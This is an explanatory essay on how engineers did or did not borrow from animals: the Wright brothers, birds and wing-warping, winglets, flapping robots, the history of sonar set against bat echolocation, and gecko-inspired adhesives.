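Each slice of a propeller blade can be treated as a small wing, and the wind-tunnel tables give the force on it at a known speed and angle. Adding up the slices gives the propeller's thrust and the power it needs. The angle changes along the blade, which is why a propeller is twisted. The calculation is difficult because the propeller also throws air backwards, so the air the blade meets is already moving. Wright and Wright recall arguing about this for months, often until they had swapped positions. The first propellers they built from the theory turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Langley or the inventor Hiram Maxim had achieved.

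On 17 December 1903 the powered machine made four flights at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The first lasted 12 seconds. The fourth lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet (260 metres) over the ground, against a wind of about 20 miles an hour.

### Orville's doubts about learning from birds

In later life Orville played down what the brothers had learned from birds. Callander reports his remark that learning to fly from them is "a good deal like learning the secret of magic from a magician", in that someone who already knows the trick sees things he would otherwise miss. Orville could think of nothing original that the brothers had learned from birds. The Spectator (1948) printed a visitor's recollection of a similar talk, in which Orville said they had watched buzzards for months and learned nothing until they could fly themselves.

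Wilbur's letter of 1900 seems to contradict this, and its early date makes it stronger evidence. He wrote it three years before the first powered flight, and before the long patent suits in which rivals questioned whether the idea of warping was the brothers' own. But the letter came a year after the kite test, so it cannot prove that he watched the buzzards before he had the idea. He may have worked out that he needed unequal angles and then recognised them in the birds. He had also read about the action of birds' wings in a book by the physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey, so he would have known roughly what to look for.

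Orville's scepticism is easier to accept on soaring. In a letter of December 1919, published by the Shapell Manuscript Foundation, he describes seeing buzzards, hawks and eagles daily at Kitty Hawk and says that attempts to imitate their flight without a motor had not been very successful. The birds depended on rising air, which an observer on the ground cannot see. In the same letter he credits the wind-tunnel work with making the powered machine possible. Wilbur did use birds as a standard of comparison, which did not require him to know how they flew. In 1905 he told Chanute that he saw little room for better efficiency on the evidence available, but that he would revise his views if birds were proved to do very much better. He proposed a test in which a crow would be shown to fly on less power than any existing machine could if its wingtips moved up and down by less than about 22 to 24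 inches (60 centimetres) at each beat.

### Ailerons and winglets

Designers soon abandoned twisting wings. Chanute described the Wrights' system to a French flying club in April 1903, and the next year Robert Esnault-Pelterie tried to copy their glider. He decided that twisting would weaken the wings, so he kept them rigid and added small movable surfaces, which people came to call ailerons, from the French for wing. Like twisting, ailerons raise the lift on one side and lower it on the other. They also suit a stiff wing, which a fast aircraft needs.

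The American builder Glenn Curtiss fitted ailerons between the upper and lower wings of his aircraft, and the Wrights sued him in 1909. Curtiss argued that the brothers could patent their mechanism but not the principle, which he said others had discovered earlier. Chanute infuriated Wilbur by saying that the basic idea of twisting wings was old. A federal appeals court upheld the Wright patents in January 1914, although nothing on Curtiss's aircraft twisted. By then, builders had applied the principle seen in buzzards first to a flexible box of wood and wire and then to a hinged flap, each less birdlike than the one before.

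Winglets, the small upright surfaces at the wingtips of many airliners, are a popular example of engineers copying birds. They are meant to reduce the drag that comes with lift. Air under a wing is at higher pressure than air above it, so some of it curls round the tip and forms a vortex, which wastes energy. Soaring birds such as vultures and eagles spread their wingtip feathers like fingers. Richard Whitcomb, the NASA engineer who developed the modern winglet in the 1970s, recalled in Invention & Technology's *I Was Sitting There with My Feet Up on the Desk* that he had read an article about these feathers and thought NASA ought to try something similar on an aeroplane.

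In the same answer, Whitcomb also mentioned a much older source, the upright wingtip plates that engineers had proposed around the start of the twentieth century. Frederick Lanchester patented some in England in 1897. These plates were flat, and their own drag cancelled the benefit. Whitcomb improved on them by designing the upright surface as carefully as a wing. NASA Tech Briefs' *Supercritical Wing Design Cuts Billions in Fuel Costs* says that the article on birds inspired him to "refine" winglets, which is probably about right. The birds prompted him to take up an existing device, and the finished design does not reproduce a row of separated feathers.

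The evidence that winglets work came from wind tunnels. Whitcomb's report, *A design approach and selected wind tunnel results at high subsonic speeds*, compares them with a plain wingtip extension that puts about the same extra bending load on the wing. A later study, *Experimental results of winglets on first, second, and third generation jet transports*, found that winglets improved the ratio of lift to drag in cruise by 4 to 8 per cent. For the structural weight they added, they gave 1.5 to 2.5 times the aerodynamic gain of longer wings. Unlike vultures, aircraft must also fit airport gates, and NASA points out that longer wings can make them too wide.

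### The return of flapping

Engineers eventually built ornithopters, or flapping-wing aircraft, that could carry people. James DeLaurier's team at the University of Toronto built an engine-powered one that flew for 14 seconds in 2006, with a small jet engine to help it take off. In 2010 Todd Reichert, from the same university, pedalled the *Snowbird* for 19.3 seconds and 145 metres after a car had towed it into the air. Adalbert Schmid reportedly made flights of up to 15 minutes near Munich in 1942, but his machine was closer to Cayley's design than to a bird, with a large fixed wing to carry the weight and small flapping wings behind it for thrust. These machines show that crewed flapping flight is possible but has little use as transport.

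Flapping flight has better prospects at the size of hummingbirds and insects. In 2011 the American company AeroVironment demonstrated a robot hummingbird that weighed 19 grams, hovered for eight minutes on its own battery and reached 11 miles an hour (18 km/h). The physics is also different at this size, because small, slow wings have a low Reynolds number. Steady flow over them gives too little lift to support an insect, so insects get the rest from unsteady flow, which changes throughout each wingbeat. As a steeply tilted wing sweeps through the air, a low-pressure vortex forms along its front edge. The vortex adds lift for as long as it stays attached, even at angles where an aeroplane's wing would stall. The wing gains more lift by rotating quickly at the end of each stroke and by passing back through the air it has just stirred up. Some insects also gain lift by clapping their wings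 together and flinging them apart.

Researchers learned this from a greatly enlarged model of a fruit fly's wings rather than from faithful copies of insects. *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control* (2026) cites the study, in which Michael Dickinson, Fritz-Olaf Lehmann and Sanjay Sane flapped the model slowly in a tank of mineral oil. The thick oil kept the Reynolds number close to the fly's, so the flow had the same pattern, but the forces were large enough to measure. The Wrights had similarly used their wind tunnel to measure the forces on fixed wings.

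Insect-sized robots have improved quickly. *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots* (2025) describes a 750-milligram robot that reached 197 centimetres per second and accelerated at 11.7 metres per second squared, somewhat faster than a falling object does. These figures were 447% and 255% above the best earlier results for a robot of this kind following a set path, which implies earlier bests of about 36 centimetres per second and 3.3 metres per second squared. The robot imitated how flies travel in straight lines broken by abrupt turns. It drew its power through a thin cable, whose pull disturbs the flight of a robot this light.

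*Model-Reference Adaptive Flight Control* (Gonçalves, Trygstad and Pérez-Arancibia, 2026) reports hovering and path-following by a 95-milligram robot, about as heavy as a honeybee. Robots this small each come out slightly different, and slightly misaligned wings push the robot sideways. The controller therefore compares the robot's motion with that of an ideal model and continually adjusts itself to reduce the difference.

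Most such robots fly only in laboratories, where cameras track them and a separate computer steers them. *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (2026) describes a 1.29-gram robot that carries its own sensors and computer. In a 30-second flight away from the cameras, with a person giving high-level commands, it avoided obstacles and landed on a sunflower. It does not yet carry its own power supply, which is a goal for later work.

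These engineers copy mainly the size and motion of insects' wings, and do not copy the nervous system that controls them. The aerobatic robot, for example, runs a neural network trained to reproduce the decisions of a conventional control program that plans ahead and allows for disturbances. This pattern agrees with the prediction from physics that copying an animal's wing should help most at the animal's own scale, but it doesn't prove that flapping is the best choice at that scale. Small drones with four propellers weigh about as much as the butterfly robot and also fly for several minutes. A fair test would compare the two on the same task with the same battery.

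### Other explanations for the Wrights' success

The Wrights gave up flapping, feathers and eventually most of the bird's shape, but they used Lilienthal's curved wing, and Wilbur believed he was copying the buzzard's method of balance. Their history therefore only partly supports the claim, often made by writers who use flight as an analogy for AI, that people flew once they stopped imitating birds.

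A simpler explanation for the timing is also that engines had become lighter. Introducing Wilbur's lecture in 1901, Chanute said that the lightest steam engines had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower fifteen years earlier and now weighed 10. The Wrights' engine gave about 12 horsepower. At the old weight, an engine of that power would have weighed 720 pounds, nearly as much as their aeroplane with its pilot. Nobody could have made the flights of 1903 in 1886, however well they understood birds. For the same reason, the failure of early flapping machines is weak evidence against flapping, since a fixed-wing machine with those engines would have stayed on the ground too.

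The brothers also had unusually good conditions for learning. They usually flew over soft sand, could tell within seconds if a design was bad, and could repair the glider and try again the same week. They made hundreds of flights before they fitted an engine. Few of their predecessors practised nearly as much, so we can't tell how much the brothers' principles helped and how much their practice did. We also have no comparable case of people who did the same work without watching birds.

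Langley is the closest comparison to the Wrights, and his failure is a reason not to credit their success to measurement alone. He ran careful experiments on air pressure, had one of the better values for Smeaton's coefficient and flew steam-driven models as early as 1896. His full-sized machine collapsed at both of its trials in 1903, a few weeks before the Wrights flew. Curtiss later rebuilt it, hoping to weaken the Wrights' patent claims, and made a few short flights. But he had strengthened the wings, changed their curvature, added a new control system and put in his own engine, so we cannot tell from those flights which of Langley's choices had kept the machine from flying.

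## Sonar and the echolocation of bats and dolphins

The Wrights could see that birds flew, but engineers built the first sonar before anyone had shown that any animal finds its way by echoes. Popular accounts often say that sonar was copied from animals. *Bat Sonar Sound* (2025), a post on a science-teaching blog, explains how bats use echoes and adds that "humans copied this idea to make useful tools", listing the sonar of ships and submarines first. BioVox also presents sonar as biomimicry, alongside aeroplane wings and Velcro. The patents and scientific papers mostly suggest that the influence ran the other way.

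### Timing an echo

Sonar sends out a sound and times the echo. The sound has to travel to the object and back, so the distance $d$ is half of what it covers in the time $t$:

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in seawater and 343 in air. An echo from a submarine 1,500 metres away takes 2 seconds to return, while the same round trip through air would take 8.7 seconds. Bats work at much shorter distances. Hunting bats detected fruit flies about 50 centimetres away, according to *Foundational discoveries of behavioral skills* (Grinnell, 2018), a history of the field by a biologist who worked on many of the experiments. The echo from a fly at that distance returns in 2.9 milliseconds.

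### Bats before 1912

The Italian naturalist Lazzaro Spallanzani found in the 1790s that blinded bats could still fly around obstacles. He then put small brass tubes in their ears. Bats with open tubes flew normally, but those whose tubes he had filled with wax lost their way, according to *Echolocation* (Oxford University Press). The Swiss naturalist Louis Jurine confirmed in 1794 that bats need their ears. Neither man realised that the bats were making sounds, because nobody at the time imagined sounds too high for people to hear.

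Georges Cuvier, the most influential naturalist of the period, thought bats navigated by an unusually fine sense of touch. Spallanzani had already coated bats in varnish and seen them fly just as well, but the University of Bristol's *The Discovery of Biosonar* notes that Cuvier's view prevailed for more than a century. In 1908 the American zoologist Hahn counted how often bats hit wires stretched across a room and also found that they needed their ears, but he did not establish what they were listening to.

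Bats had long been living proof that echo ranging works, but this did not help inventors, because an existence proof is useful only to someone who knows what the organism is doing.

### Inventors after the Titanic

The Titanic hit an iceberg in April 1912. Within a week, the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson applied for a patent on finding objects by echoes in air, and he soon applied for another on doing so under water, according to DOSITS's *The First Practical Uses of Underwater Acoustics*. The second patent proposed using ultrasound, sound too high for people to hear, but no equipment of the time could produce it with enough power (Acoustics Today, 2019).

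Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the Maxim machine gun, did start from bats. His pamphlet *A New System for Preventing Collisions at Sea* (June 1912) proposed giving ships the bat's "sixth sense". He had read in a popular natural history's account of Spallanzani that bats with wax in their ears still avoided obstacles, so he ruled out hearing. He was certain ("We know it must be true because it cannot be otherwise") that a bat's wings, beating ten or twelve times a second, send out waves too low for people to hear, and that flaps of skin on its face feel the echoes.

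Maxim's apparatus was a steam siren on the main deck that would send 14 or 15 vibrations a second through the air, with at least 300,000 times the energy of a bat's wingbeat. A diaphragm stretched over a drum would pick up the echo and ring a bell, with larger objects ringing larger bells. A second receiver would draw the echo on a moving strip of paper so that the crew could read off the distance. *A New System for Preventing Collisions at Sea* mentions the high "voice of bats", which about half of people can hear, but dismisses very high notes as too weak to be useful at sea. Bats echolocate with very high notes, not with the wingbeats whose frequency Maxim copied.

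Richardson applied for his first patent about two months before Maxim's pamphlet appeared, so the dates don't support Grinnell's claim that the idea of sonar began with Maxim. The idea of using echoes was also older than either man's proposal. François Arago suggested in 1807 that sailors could measure the depth of the sea by timing an echo from the bottom. Maxim wrote that people had already tried sounding a siren at sea and listening for echoes, but that this had failed because the blast left the listeners unable to hear anything faint.

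Working sonar equipment came from people trying to improve underwater signalling. The Submarine Signal Company of Boston used underwater bells to warn ships of hazards, and ships listened for the bells with hydrophones, or underwater microphones, which also picked up engines and splashing water. In mid-April 1912 the company asked Reginald Fessenden, a radio engineer, to filter out the noise. He suggested replacing the bells with a louder, electrically driven source that could send Morse code. IEEE-USA InSight dates his patent application for this oscillator to 29 January 1913 and its trial at sea to 1914. The oscillator could also send out a sound and pick up its echo.

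### Ultrasound against submarines

During the First World War, Constantin Chilowsky, a Russian engineer working in France, built on Richardson's idea to propose a way of detecting submarines. The French government asked the physicist Paul Langevin to assess it. The two men worked together for a while, but they got on badly and Chilowsky left.

Navies needed a better way to find submarines than listening for their engines. According to *Langevin and the Discovery of Active Sonar*, hydrophones on ships helped sink only three or four German submarines. An echo could reveal a silent submarine, but the sound had to travel in a beam for the crew to know where the echo came from. *Paul Langevin, U-boats, and ultrasonics* (Duck, 2022) explains why this required ultrasound. An underwater source forms a beam only if it is at least about five wavelengths across, and the wavelength is $\lambda = c/f$,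 where $c$ is the speed of sound and $f$ is the frequency. At 1,000 vibrations a second (1 kilohertz, or kHz), the wavelength in seawater is 1.5 metres, so the source would have to be 7.5 metres wide, compared with only 7.5 centimetres at 100 kHz.

By the same rule, Maxim would have needed a trumpet about 115 metres wide to aim his siren's sound, because fifteen vibrations a second in air have a wavelength of about 23 metres. His crew would have learned little about an iceberg's direction by turning the siren from side to side, as he intended.

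Langevin made his ultrasound with quartz, which expands and contracts under a changing voltage. Jacques and Pierre Curie had discovered this effect, piezoelectricity, in 1880. In 1917 Langevin built a source from quartz crystals between two steel plates, and DOSITS's *World War I* reports that in 1918 the method produced echoes from a submarine as far away as 1,500 metres. He could not have copied the use of ultrasound from bats, because nobody yet knew that bats used it.

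### How engineering helped explain bats

In 1920 Hartridge suggested that bats might use ultrasound. He pointed out that low-frequency waves would hardly bounce off the small things a bat has to avoid. When an object is much smaller than the wavelength, the strength of its echo grows with the fourth power of the frequency, so doubling the frequency makes the echo sixteen times as strong. Hartridge wrote this two years after Langevin got echoes from a submarine, but the dates alone can't show that the wartime work gave him the idea.

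Donald Griffin, a Harvard undergraduate who studied bat migration, had not read Hartridge. In his autobiographical essay *Donald R. Griffin* (1998), he recalls that two acquaintances told him about George Washington Pierce, a physics professor whose new apparatus could detect the ultrasound of grasshoppers. Pierce also developed devices for measuring sea depth by echo (Acoustics Today, 2016). When Griffin brought him a cage of bats, the apparatus clicked and rattled whenever the bats were active. But it rarely picked up anything from bats in flight, so in their 1938 paper Griffin and Pierce claimed only that bats could produce ultrasound.

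Griffin and a fellow student, Robert Galambos, later found out why. The bats' calls and the detector were both highly directional, and the detector worked well when they pointed it straight at an approaching bat. They then tied and sealed bats' mouths shut. The bats could still hear, but they blundered about helplessly until the seal opened, even by a tiny crack. These results, published in 1941, showed that bats need both to call and to hear.

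Pierce's apparatus made bat echolocation much easier to discover, but a careful observer could discover it without the equipment. Sven Dijkgraaf, working in the German-occupied Netherlands, had no ultrasound detector and no access to current journals. He repeated many of Spallanzani's experiments, noticed faint ticking sounds as the bats flew past, and worked out that they were using echoes.

The biologists also had trouble persuading their colleagues. Griffin remembered that most people found any likeness between bats and the newest electronics "not only implausible but emotionally repugnant", according to Science News. In 1944 he proposed the word "echolocation" for any use of echoes to find things, whether by bats, blind people, ships' depth sounders or radar, which uses radio waves instead of sound. He later called radar and sonar "artificial bats", although engineers had developed both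 before biologists discovered that bats echolocate.

Early news reports generally had the order right. In August 1946 the same magazine ran the headline *System Similar to Radar Not New to Bats*, which explained bats by comparing them to a machine its readers had heard of. Later writers treated the similarity as evidence of influence. Drentea, in *Who Invented Radar?*, begins the history of radar with Spallanzani, and Everything Everywhere says the discovery of 1938 had a profound impact on sonar, although sonar had been detecting submarines for twenty years by then.

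Biologists discovered echolocation in dolphins later still. *How Animals Communicate* explains that they discovered it in whales and porpoises only once they could convert underwater sounds into sounds in air, and the earliest paper it cites dates from 1949.

### Frequency sweeps

Sonar as a whole did not come from bats, but engineers might still have borrowed a refinement from them, and the most likely candidate is the frequency sweep. A little brown bat's call drops from about 80 to 40 kHz within a few thousandths of a second, and many radars also change frequency during each pulse.

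Sweeps help to separate objects that are close together in range. If one object is a distance $\Delta R$ behind another, its echo arrives later by $2\Delta R/c$. With a plain tone lasting a time $T$, the two echoes overlap unless

$$\Delta R > \frac{cT}{2}$$

MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives 3 milliseconds as a typical length for a bat's call. In air, a plain tone of that length would blur together any two objects less than about 51 centimetres apart. A shorter pulse would separate them, but it would carry less energy and reach less far unless it were louder.

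Klauder, Price and colleagues (1960), in *The Theory and Design of Chirp Radars*, describe how a sweep avoids this compromise. Think of the long pulse as a row of short ones, each at its own frequency. The receiver holds back whichever frequency arrives first for the longest time, the next for slightly less, and so on, so that they all come out together as one short, strong pulse. Its length depends on the range of frequencies $B$ that the sweep covers, and no longer on $T$. The smallest separation becomes roughly

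$$\Delta R \approx \frac{c}{2B} = \frac{343}{2 \times 40{,}000} \approx 0.0043 \text{ metres}$$

or about 4 millimetres. The improvement over the plain tone is $T \times B$, which here is 120. By coincidence, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories had demonstrated a radar pulse with the same factor by 1960.

Griffin first saw the frequency sweep in bats' calls in early 1946, when he borrowed a better microphone and displayed the calls on an oscilloscope. Pierce's detector had been too crude to show it. But the physicist Robert Dicke had already applied for a patent on a radar with swept pulses on 14 September 1945. Dicke's *Object detection system* explains that short pulses with enough energy needed such high voltages that sparks jumped inside the transmitter and at the antenna. He proposed sending a longer, weaker pulse and compressing the echo.

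The origin of Bell Laboratories' version is less clear from dates alone, because Sidney Darlington proposed it in 1947, after Griffin's first report on the sweeps. Klauder and colleagues trace it to Darlington's mathematical work on waveguides, the metal pipes that carry radio waves. Since Dicke had reached the same method earlier, there is little reason to suppose that Bell's engineers needed the example of bats.

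Bats and radar engineers independently converged on similar solutions to the same problem. Both had to put more energy into a pulse without raising its peak power, and still tell nearby objects apart. Physics offers only a few ways to do this. Polašek's argument that convergence is evidence of physical limits is safer here than for related animals, because bats and radar sets share no ancestry.

The convergence has limits. Horseshoe bats send out long calls, 65 milliseconds on average, that stay at one frequency until a short sweep at the end. The steady part helps the bats notice the changes in pitch and loudness that an insect's beating wings cause in the echo. The receivers may also differ even where the signals match.

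### Radar theory applied to the bat's brain

In the 1960s, researchers began to use radar theory to explain how bats process echoes. Acoustics Today (2017) notes that a swept-pulse receiver splits the echo into separate frequencies before delaying each one, much as different cells in the inner ear respond to different frequencies. This similarity made it reasonable to ask whether a bat's brain compresses echoes too. Similarly, a learning algorithm from computer science later helped to explain recordings from animals in research on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain.

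Engineers' methods also made better experiments possible. James Simmons trained big brown bats to choose the nearer of two targets, and they could detect a difference in distance of 12 to 13 millimetres. He then replaced the targets with loudspeakers that played each bat's calls back after an electronic delay. The bats did equally well with these phantom targets, which showed that they judge distance by the delay. In a later version, bats noticed when an echo's delay jumped back and forth by one or two millionths of a second, equivalent to less than half a millimetre of distance. Researchers still disagree about how a nervous system could do this.

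Griffin and engineers from MIT Lincoln Laboratory had meanwhile compared bats' performance with the predictions of detection theory. They filled a room with noise from banks of loudspeakers while bats flew between thin wires. The theory predicted that the bats would need echoes with about ten times as much energy as the noise in each unit of bandwidth. They managed with about a third as much energy as the noise, roughly a thirtieth of the predicted amount. The researchers attributed the difference to the bats' two ears and their habit of approaching the wires at an angle, neither of which the simple calculation had included.

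A simulation can also test whether a simple explanation is enough. *Braitenberg Vehicles as Computational Tools for Research in Neuroscience* describes a simulated bat by Vanderelst and colleagues that avoided obstacles by turning towards whichever of its two ultrasonic sensors received the weaker echo. It did not build a three-dimensional map of its surroundings. Real bats may still build one, but they would not need it just to avoid collisions.

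### Where animals still do better

The principle of echo ranging was fairly easy to discover without studying animals. Making sense of many overlapping echoes is much harder. In tests by Fred Webster, bats learned to catch mealworms that a small launcher threw into the air. They could pick out a mealworm from small discs, spheres and cylinders, or catch one from a group of a dozen within a cubic foot (28 litres). They tended to turn away only when there were 25 or more. Rolled-up adhesive tape of the right size and shape did fool them.

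Simple robot sonar is much worse at this. Acoustics Today (2020) describes how roboticists adopted ultrasonic range finders that camera makers had abandoned. These devices measured the time until an echo exceeded a fixed loudness, which made them vulnerable to noise, and they sometimes missed objects. However, a bat's advantage over such simple devices is little evidence of how it compares with the best modern sonar.

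The US Navy has trained bottlenose dolphins to find mines buried in the seabed, where sediment weakens the echo and stones and shells return echoes of their own. Sound travels roughly four times faster in water than in air, so by the formula above a dolphin would need a bandwidth of about 175 kHz to match the 4 millimetres of the bat's sweep. The Navy's use of dolphins is evidence that they are good at finding buried mines, but it doesn't show how much of that ability comes from their signals or hearing and how much from swimming around an object and listening from several sides. An engineer who copied only the dolphin's click might therefore gain very little.

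Some engineers now copy bats deliberately, and more closely than the pioneers of sonar did. R&D World's *Bats Ears Inspire SONAR Engineering* describes a project that mapped how ear shapes differ between species, in the hope of finding new ways to steer waves. Rolf Mueller's group works with horseshoe bats, which call through their noses. Folds of skin around the nostrils shape the outgoing sound, and more than 20 muscles change the shape of the ears while the bat listens. Mueller suspects these movements give the bat several views of an object from a single echo.

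His group built a robot with a mechanical nose and flexible ears and sent it through woodland on a zip line to record the echoes from trees and branches, as Science News describes. The robot could only follow the zip line, so these runs could not show that it navigates better than one with ordinary sonar. To test the ears, the group could send the robot along the same route with its ears fixed and compare how well a computer recognises the branches from each set of echoes.

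Mueller hopes to put such a system on a flying drone or an underwater robot. The drone seems better suited to close copying, since it could be about the size of a bat and use the same frequencies in air. Sound of 80 kHz has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres in air and 19 in water, so an underwater ear that shaped sound in the same way would have to be more than four times as large or work at more than four times the frequency. It would also need a different material, because soft tissue reflects sound well in air but barely reflects it in water.

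## Materials modelled on geckos, silk, shells and shark skin

Gecko toes and spider silk get their properties from structures far too small to carve or assemble by hand. Animals grow these structures, so engineers have to invent another way to make them. Several attempts to copy natural materials have succeeded or failed at this manufacturing step.

### Burrs and lotus leaves

Velcro began with a structure whose purpose was obvious under a microscope. The New York Times (2025) recounts that the Swiss engineer George de Mestral came back from a hunting trip in 1941 with burdock burrs stuck to his trousers and his dog. When he magnified the burrs, he saw thousands of tiny hooks, which catch in passing fur and spread the plant's seeds.

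De Mestral's fastener kept the shape of the burr's hook and little else. A burr only has to cling to whatever brushes against it, but a fastener needs a second surface that fits the hooks and releases them on demand. According to the American Physical Society, the hooks and loops in de Mestral's early attempts did not match in size. A weaver working by hand on a small loom then made two cotton tapes that held as strongly as burrs. De Mestral later replaced the cotton with nylon, which formed nearly indestructible hooks when sewn under infrared light. *Velcro still has holding power*, in Inventors Digest, lists his American patent of September 1955, which covers both a "velvet type fabric" and the method of producing it.

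The lotus leaf also has a visible structure, but its effect needed more explanation. In the 1970s the German botanist Wilhelm Barthlott noticed that smooth leaves always needed cleaning before he could put them in an electron microscope, while some rough ones were already clean. He and Christoph Neinhuis published an explanation in 1997. Small bumps cover a lotus leaf, and much finer wax crystals cover the bumps. A water drop rests on the tips with air beneath it.

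The standard measure of how well a surface repels water is the contact angle, the angle at which the edge of a drop meets the surface. If a flat surface gives an angle $\theta$, and the drop on the rough surface touches solid material over only a fraction $f$ of the area beneath it, the new angle $\theta^*$ follows from

$$\cos\theta^* = f\,(1+\cos\theta) - 1$$

A water drop on a flat waxy surface has a contact angle of about 110 degrees. If the surface is rough and the drop touches only the tips of the bumps, over a tenth of the area beneath it, the angle rises to about 159 degrees and the drop is nearly a ball. It rolls off at a slight tilt and takes dirt with it, because the dirt also touches only the tips.

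Any water-repellent material with roughness of the right size should behave this way. Lotusan, a façade paint that went on sale in Germany in 1999, copies the lotus leaf's roughness and water repellency. But the paint can't grow new wax as the leaf does, so rubbing or weathering that flattens its bumps does lasting damage.

### How geckos stick

Gecko toes repel water as strongly as a lotus leaf. In *Evidence for van der Waals adhesion in gecko setae*, Autumn, Sitti and colleagues (2002) measured a contact angle of 161 degrees on the toes. They were trying to settle how geckos hold on to smooth walls, which people had wondered about since Aristotle.

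*Effective Elastic Modulus of Structured Adhesives* describes four levels of structure on the underside of the toes of the tokay gecko, a large Asian species. Each toe pad has 15 to 20 flaps of skin. The flaps carry about 14,000 hairs per square millimetre, called setae, which are 30 to 130 micrometres long. Each seta splits into branches 200 to 300 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the branches end in flattened tips.

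In 2002, two explanations remained for how geckos cling to walls. A film of water, perhaps only a molecule thick, might pull the toe and the wall together, or the tips of the toe hairs might stick by van der Waals forces, weak attractions between all molecules at very short range. Earlier tests could not separate the two because the surfaces on which geckos slipped both repelled water and produced weak van der Waals forces.

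Autumn and colleagues therefore chose the semiconductor gallium arsenide, which repels water but should still attract the toe strongly by van der Waals forces. For comparison they used silicon dioxide, on which water spreads out completely. They pressed single toes of nine live geckos against each surface and pulled until the toes slipped. The toes held 0.213 newtons per square millimetre on gallium arsenide and 0.218 on silicon dioxide, a difference well within measurement error. Single setae glued to a pin also held almost equally well on wettable and water-repellent silicon, at about 40 micronewtons each. If the grip depended on water, it should have failed on the repellent surfaces.

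Autumn and colleagues then made artificial tips by pressing a fine probe into wax and filling the dents with silicone rubber or with polyester resin, which was about 1,500 times as stiff. The rubber tips held 181 billionths of a newton and the polyester tips 294, close to the 185 and 280 predicted by a standard theory of adhesion. They concluded that size and shape matter far more than surface chemistry. Chemistry still made some difference. The polyester tips held about 60% more, and according to the theory most of that came from their surface. But engineers did not have to make gecko keratin, the protein of the setae, to get this kind of adhesion.

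### Dividing one contact into many

The adhesion theory also explains why a gecko has so many tips. The force needed to pull a rounded contact of radius $R$ off a flat surface is

$$F = \tfrac{3}{2}\pi R W$$

where $W$ is the energy needed to separate a unit area of the two materials. The force grows with the radius, while the area that the contact occupies grows with the square of the radius. Small contacts therefore hold more for their area. If $n$ small contacts take up the same area as the original one, each has a radius of $R/\sqrt{n}$, and together they hold

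$$F_n = n \times \tfrac{3}{2}\pi \frac{R}{\sqrt{n}}\, W = \sqrt{n}\,F$$

Ten thousand small contacts would hold 100 times as much as the single large one. Researchers call this contact splitting.

Autumn and colleagues used the same theory to predict the size of the tips of a gecko's foot hairs, or setae, from the strength of its grip. For tightly packed tips, the force per unit area is $3W/2R$. Their measurement of 40 micronewtons per seta, at 14,400 setae per square millimetre, gives 576,000 newtons per square metre. With a typical $W$ of 50 to 60 millijoules per square metre, the radius $R$ should be 0.13 to 0.16 micrometres, close to what electron microscopes show. They call the calculation a gross approximation, and real tips are flat triangles rather than hemispheres.

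The square-root rule gives the best-case gain. Labonte and Federle (2015) point out in *Scaling and biomechanics of surface attachment in climbing animals* that the small contacts can't fill the whole area, because hairs that stand too close together clump. If the contacts fill a fraction $\delta$ of the area, the gain falls to $\sqrt{n\delta}$. Unbranched hairs can fill at most about 0.3 to 0.5 of the area, so with $\delta$ at 0.4, the ten thousand contacts would give a gain of 63. Geckos and spiders can use finer tips without clumping because their hairs branch.

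The gain from splitting one contact into $n$ smaller ones also depends on their shape. The review *Controlled Dry Adhesion of Bio-Inspired Fibrillar Polymers* (Xu, Emami and Khaleghian, 2025) gives the gain as $n^s$, where $s$ is 1/2 for a hemisphere, 1/4 for a flat-ended post and 0 for a suction cup. Ten thousand flat posts would therefore increase adhesion only by a factor of 10, and ten thousand suction cups would not increase it at all. All of these figures assume that the contacts share the load equally and let go at the same time.

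### Large pads, rough walls and dirt

Early work on synthetic versions relied on that assumption. *Organismal Design and Biomimetics* describes a "gecko tape" that Andre Geim and colleagues made from dense arrays of flexible plastic pillars. Geim's group reasoned that force would grow in proportion to area, so tape covering a person's palms, more than 200 square centimetres, could hold the person up. At a gecko's strength of about 10 newtons per square centimetre, the palms would hold 2,000 newtons, the weight of 200 kilograms. The group had enough tape to hang up a toy but did not produce a version that could hold a person.

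On a large pad, a slight tilt or bend puts most of the load on one edge. The hairs there detach, the load shifts to the next row, and the pad peels off at a small fraction of its theoretical strength. Labonte and Federle reported in 2015 that most synthetic versions had failed to stick well enough at everyday sizes. Sticking also gets harder as the body gets larger. By the square-cube law, if a 70-gram gecko were scaled up to 70 kilograms, each square centimetre of its toes would have to carry ten times the load.

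The most successful large pad has no hairs. *Looking beyond fibrillar features to scale gecko-like adhesion* (2011), by Michael Bartlett, Alfred Crosby and colleagues, describes a hand-sized pad that held up to 2,950 newtons, or 29.5 per square centimetre. Their design follows from a different relation,

$$F \propto \sqrt{G\,\frac{A}{C}}$$

in which $G$ is the energy needed to separate a unit area, $A$ is the area of contact and $C$ is the compliance, or how far the pad gives under a unit of load. A pad needs to be soft to make contact over a large area, but it also needs to resist stretching in the direction of the load. Crosby's group combined the two by bonding a soft rubbery layer to stiff fabric, which drapes over a surface but hardly stretches. Making the pad 100 times as stiff without losing any contact would raise the force tenfold.

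UMass Amherst's *Geckskin, a UMass-born Technology, Inspires Innovative Applications* (2024) explains unusually clearly what came from the animal. Crosby's group was already working with stiff fabrics and asked the biologist Duncan Irschick whether geckos had anything similar. The two groups found stiff tendons running into the toe pads, and the finished design includes a synthetic tendon woven into the fabric. Crosby's group took the goal and some of the details from the gecko, but the main idea came from research on adhesives. The work led to at least one household product, a reusable seal for doors and windows.

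Rough surfaces remain difficult for pads with hairs or pillars, because fewer tips reach the surface. Kim and Varenberg (2019), in *Contact splitting in dry adhesion and friction*, tested whole and split wall-shaped silicone structures on surfaces spanning four orders of magnitude in roughness. The split ones performed better, but both gripped less as roughness increased. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Gecko-Inspired Intelligent Adhesive Structures for Rough Surfaces*, copied a second level of the gecko's structure by putting a layer of small pillars on top of a layer of slanted, flexible ones. In a simulation on a rough surface, the two-level pad held 0.81 newtons and an ordinary one held 0.17. This nearly fivefold gain from one extra level suggests that much of the gecko's ability to grip real walls comes from having several levels.

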